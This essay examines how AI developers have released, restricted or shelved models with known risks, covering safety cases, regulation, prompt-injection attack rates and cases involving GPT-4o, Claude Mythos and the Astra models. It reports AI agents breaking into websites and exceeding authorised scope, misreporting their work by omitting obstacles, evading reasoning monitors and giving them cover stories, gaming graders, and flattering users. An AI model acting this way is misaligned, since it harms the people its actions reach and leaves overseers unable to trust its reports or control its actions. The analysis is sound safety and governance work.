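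Laying out an argument this way helps critics find the claim that the others depend on. Anthropic notes that several of its eight claims would fail if the first were false. The claims are therefore not independent layers of protection. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice a serious problem. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and nobody noticed until a later review.

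The main objection to safety cases for AI is that the method suits mature systems. An engineer writing one for a reactor can use measured failure rates, decades of operating experience and a design that stays the same for years. Nobody can derive an AI model's behaviour from its design in that way, and a new model may replace it within months. Anthropic's February argument rested partly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which companies had used widely without signs of coherent dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, so the company expected the same of it. Anthropic said it couldn't use this argument for every future model. The argument is weakest after a large jump in capability, which is also when people most need reassurance.

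Even for mature technology, writing a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

Safety cases still have some use for AI despite these gaps, because the alternative is usually a less organised argument with the same gaps. But developers should treat an AI safety case as a rationale for proceeding with one model for a few months.

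### What the law requires before release

The EU comes closest to a legal rule on accepting risk. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must set criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, including a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. Otherwise, they have to add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report justifying their decision. These companies therefore still have a form of the commitment to pause in Europe, although each writes its own criteria. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

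California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but it sets no level of risk above which they may not release a model. Each developer must publish a framework for managing that risk and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

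The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. But if a company's most detailed commitments are in a voluntary document, a regulator may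 be unable to punish it for breaking them.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from practice in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored only 52%.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked eight experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential risks. The institute wants stricter rules, and its criteria reflect that. The grades measure documents and stated practices more than the danger of any particular model.

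METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examines the arguments themselves. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft as well as the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, concludes that the February report's section on automated research does not adequately support its conclusion. An important piece of evidence in that section was a survey of 16 employees, and METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

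In October 2026, Mowshowitz summarised METR's position as questioning Anthropic's methods while agreeing with its conclusion that the risk was low. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved the February report before METR found the weakness in its argument, and Anthropic's policy still doesn't require them to wait for an outside review to finish before they sign.

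## What AI developers have done with weaknesses they knew of

AI developers have released products with a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, overruled their own testers, limited a model to selected partners, and abandoned a release shortly before its planned date. They have published enough to show what they knew and why they made these decisions. They often document their reasons better than the limits that would have made them stop.

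### Agents that obey the wrong person

AI agents that read web pages or email are vulnerable to prompt injection, planted text that overrides their instructions. Such text might cause an agent with access to a mailbox to send private messages to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow.

The developers knew that prompt injection was unsolved when they released their agents. In October 2025, as OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, its security chief Dane Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Two months later the company wrote that the problem, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now treats it like the manipulation of human employees.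 On that view, companies have to limit what a deceived agent can do, because some attacks will always get through. The developers have accepted this risk rather than deferred it, since they don't expect a complete fix.

AI developers released agents with known weaknesses because agents are useful and because some attacks appear only in real use. Anthropic gave the second reason in August 2025, when it offered a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 paying users. It blocked the agent from financial sites and some other categories of site, and made it ask permission before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. By the end of 2025 it had opened the agent to all paying subscribers. OpenAI's agent in Atlas could not download files, install extensions or run code in the browser, and it paused on sensitive sites such as banks.

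Asking the user for permission is a weaker protection than it seems, because the agent has to recognise when to ask and the user has to read the request instead of clicking it away. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released in July, the flagship version scored 0.98 out of 1 for seeking confirmation of financial transactions and 0.93 for a general set of risky actions.

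OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests how much the confirmation rules help in confusing office tasks. The rules cut the share of runs with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Data leaks did not fall for Astra. Most of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the model itself, which left few harmful outcomes for the rules to prevent.

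### What the attack figures mean

Developers and outside testers now publish how often attacks succeed:

| System | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 test cases | 23.6% without the new defences, 11.2% with them |
| Anthropic's model of February 2026 | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| The same model | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
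| GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Up to 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, late 2026 | 15 different attacks | 2.3% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, late 2026 | 15 different attacks | 94.3% |

The February figures come from VentureBeat. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, which had the security company Gray Swan run 1,810 selected attacks. Gray Swan also produced the figures for Gemini and Nemotron, which UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The tests differ, so only some of the rows are comparable.

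An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt on the February model had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. Even with 200 attempts, the rate was only 78.6%, so some situations must be far easier to attack than others. The average doesn't show this variation, and an attacker will look for the easy situations.

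The measured improvement also depends on which attacks are used. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's automated attacker, which searches for weaknesses that the company can then fix before wider release. Against indirect attacks from that system, Astra failed on 0.21% of queries, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold improvement. Against Gray Swan's attacks over 15 attempts, the improvement was about threefold. Because OpenAI had used its own attacker in training, the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how Astra would perform against an unfamiliar attacker.

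According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into the chat much better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Agents are exposed mainly to the second kind.

The progress is real, and 2.3% is low for a test of this type. But if attackers put 15 such attacks in front of each of 100,000 agents and the test matched real use, the attacks would still succeed against about 2,300 agents. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents can access. The risk is probably tolerable for an agent that compares hotel prices while logged out of all accounts. It is much harder to defend for an agent that can read a company's mail and send messages, and the harm would also fall on people who wrote to the company and never agreed to let an agent read their mail.

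Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an attack success rate above which it would keep an agent off the market. Without such a limit, buyers can see that the rates are falling but can't tell whether they were ever low enough.

### The GPT-4o update

Prompt injection had been measured before these agents were released, but in April 2025 OpenAI received a warning that it couldn't measure. It was about to update GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, when some of its expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name the fault, which turned out to be sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

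The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users given it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company later described its choice as whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update and completed the rollout on 25 April.

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

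A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Users' liking for flattery therefore helped to cause the fault and made it look like an improvement, and the testers were the only part of the process that did not depend on what users liked.

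The update was also easy to postpone. In the delay formula, the monthly loss from waiting was close to zero, since ChatGPT already had a working GPT-4o. OpenAI could have taken a week to find out what the testers meant and lost almost nothing. It called the launch "the wrong call", and it could have known that at the time, because even a small chance that the testers were right would have justified the week.

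OpenAI published new rules for releases on 2 May. Under these rules, it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only an impression and the trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers, and notice of changes it had previously considered too small to announce.

### Claude Mythos Preview

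On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to offer to the general public. The unresolved risk was the model's ability to find serious flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Mythos had found thousands of these flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The owners of the software had so far repaired less than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found.

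Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests before it released models of this class widely. It tested some of these safeguards later that month on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7.

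This is an unusually good case for waiting because the product could become less dangerous without being changed. Each repaired flaw left less for the product to attack. A delay is normally worthwhile only if the developer uses it to improve the product.

However, the head start lasted only about five months. Four months after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that it might have a model with similarly alarming abilities, and in September it put that model on general release. Organisations that were not among Anthropic's partners, or that were slow to install fixes, benefited little from the head start. Restricting access also works only if outsiders cannot get around the restriction, and within weeks of the launch Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group had reached Mythos through a contractor's systems.

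Anthropic widened access after a delay of several months. It had stressed in April that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so imposing and lifting it were both matters of judgement, with no measurable condition that outsiders could check.

### OpenAI pauses, then releases GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions of 2026 began with an accident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on very hard hacking exercises. On the evening of 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unfinished model called Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

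Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its framework required, and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety.

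OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes some effects of the decision. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, and the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research.

Critics thought this was too little. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that keeping people in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company. He wanted governments to stop development of such systems altogether.

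OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be critical. By then it had concluded that the model did cross that threshold. Its argument for going ahead rested on stronger safeguards and on better behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's:

- When a task ran into a barrier such as a refused login, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
- In hacking exercises with a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target, Sol seriously attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time. Astra never did.
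- In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra drew about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in a test did not show the model would respect every limit elsewhere. The report also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was therefore relying a little more on the model behaving well and a little less on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

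### GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorised, and it did not report accurately enough on the work it had done. In some tests the model failed to disclose actions it had taken.

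Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that, according to Jain, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that helps an agent work through a bug also makes it more dangerous when a rule stands in its way.

In July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 with a fault of this kind. The model went beyond the user's intentions more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI considered the absolute rates low enough to release it. The main developments between that release and the September decision were the Hugging Face break-in and what OpenAI found when it looked for more incidents. The week before the September decision, it disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it paused the training of its most advanced models until it was confident of additional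 safeguards.

The decision also fits the rule that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update. In 2025 it let favourable numbers outweigh a vague concern about behaviour. Seventeen months later it gave up a planned release because of the model's behaviour, although the model was better at finishing its tasks. This time the testers could name the fault and had results that demonstrated it, so the rule was easier to follow than it would have been with another vague concern.

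OpenAI resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now writes safety cases, demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

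### Did GPT-6.2 Astra meet the standard?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. OpenAI presumably judged that the model met its standard for release, but Jain had not quantified that standard in the September statements.

The published results are mixed, and they are least reassuring on one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault called "Blocker Deception". The new models may well report their work more honestly than the shelved GPT-6.1 did, but they were worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

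The evidence on keeping within limits is better. Gray Swan tested how often models exploit a gap in the grading of a task instead of doing the task. According to UA.News, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, while the highest was 62.8%. But OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so these findings weaken the good results too. Mowshowitz goes further. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

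Outside testing led OpenAI to correct a weakness before this release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes an early version, supplied with the external filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help getting around the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of filters had refused throughout, so without the correction the public would still have had some protection, but from one layer instead of two.

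### Models that stay inside the company

Staff can go on using a shelved model for research and programming. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do harm outside the company before any customer has used it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning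 or gave their monitors a cover story.

These anonymous accounts may come from people who are more worried than their colleagues, and they do not show how common the view is. But their claims about monitoring match what OpenAI has published about Astra.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited a delay in the first stage of training a recent model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a six-week delay of this kind and adds that, according to Anthropic, no security incident had prompted it.

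Anthropic is right about this. Internal use removes some dangers, since criminals can't ask the model for help and far fewer people depend on it, but it may increase others. Staff give the model access to valuable systems, including the code and experiments used to build its successor, and outsiders have less chance to notice a fault. A company can also come to depend on a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

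Anthropic and OpenAI now have some checks on internal use. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before giving an early version to staff widely. OpenAI introduced tests that a model based on Astra must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

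That last rule rightly requires a stop when there is doubt. But a model could still act for up to an hour after detection, which is a long time for a system that works much faster than a human intruder, and the rule applies only to what the monitors notice. Before August, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools.

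OpenAI's leaders have also proposed industry-wide limits that would take effect before release. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits its preferred measure of capability is hard to compare between laboratories. Still, unlike a rule about releases, a limit on capability would cover models that are never released.

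### Which version did they test? GPT-5.4 Pro

A developer can also leave a risk unresolved by not testing the version that people use, or by not publishing the results. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also sold GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing power on each answer, without publishing separate safety evaluations for it. Critics objected that the most capable version had the least public evidence about its safety.

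The best defence of the omission is that a Pro version is not a new model. If it has the same training and refuses the same kinds of requests, most of the results should carry over, and repeating every test would take time and reveal little. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether the model refuses to write threats.

It is much less persuasive for dangerous abilities, where extra effort can turn an occasional success into a regular one. If a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts, a version that makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a successful one would succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). That version could then reach a threshold that the ordinary version falls well short of.

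OpenAI may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders could not know whether it had. Its later practice is better. The GPT-5.6 card shows how performance changes with effort instead of giving a single score, so readers can see whether a dangerous ability is still rising at the highest setting.

### How the cases compare

| | Could the developer withdraw it? | Would anyone see the harm? | Was there a stated condition for going ahead? |
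|---|---|---|---|
| Agents open to prompt injection | Yes, but it could not recover stolen data. | Often not. The victim may never learn of the attack. | Limits on use, but no maximum attack rate. |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, in about a day. | Yes for flattery in general, much less for its effect on one vulnerable person. | None for sycophancy. |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access, yes. Knowledge of unrepaired flaws, no. | Only in part. It is hard to trace an attack to a model. | Better safeguards, with no published measure of when they would be good enough. |
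| GPT-6.1 Astra | It never reached the public. | In tests, yes. In use, false reports would hide it. | An internal bar, without a published figure. |
| Internal use of Astra models | Staff can stop a run, but not undo a break-in. | Only if the monitors catch it. | Yes, since August 2026: security, monitoring and tests of alignment. |

OpenAI could recover from its mistake with GPT-4o because the fault was easy to see and the previous version was ready to be restored. The fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder to correct after release. Users learn what an agent has done largely from its own reports, so when a model leaves things out of them, its other faults are harder to find too. Releasing the model to a small group would not have solved this, because those users would have relied on the same incomplete reports.

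When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it could have published the model's score and the pass mark. Readers of the November results would then have known whether GPT-6.2 had passed the test its predecessor failed, or whether OpenAI had decided that a somewhat better score was good enough.
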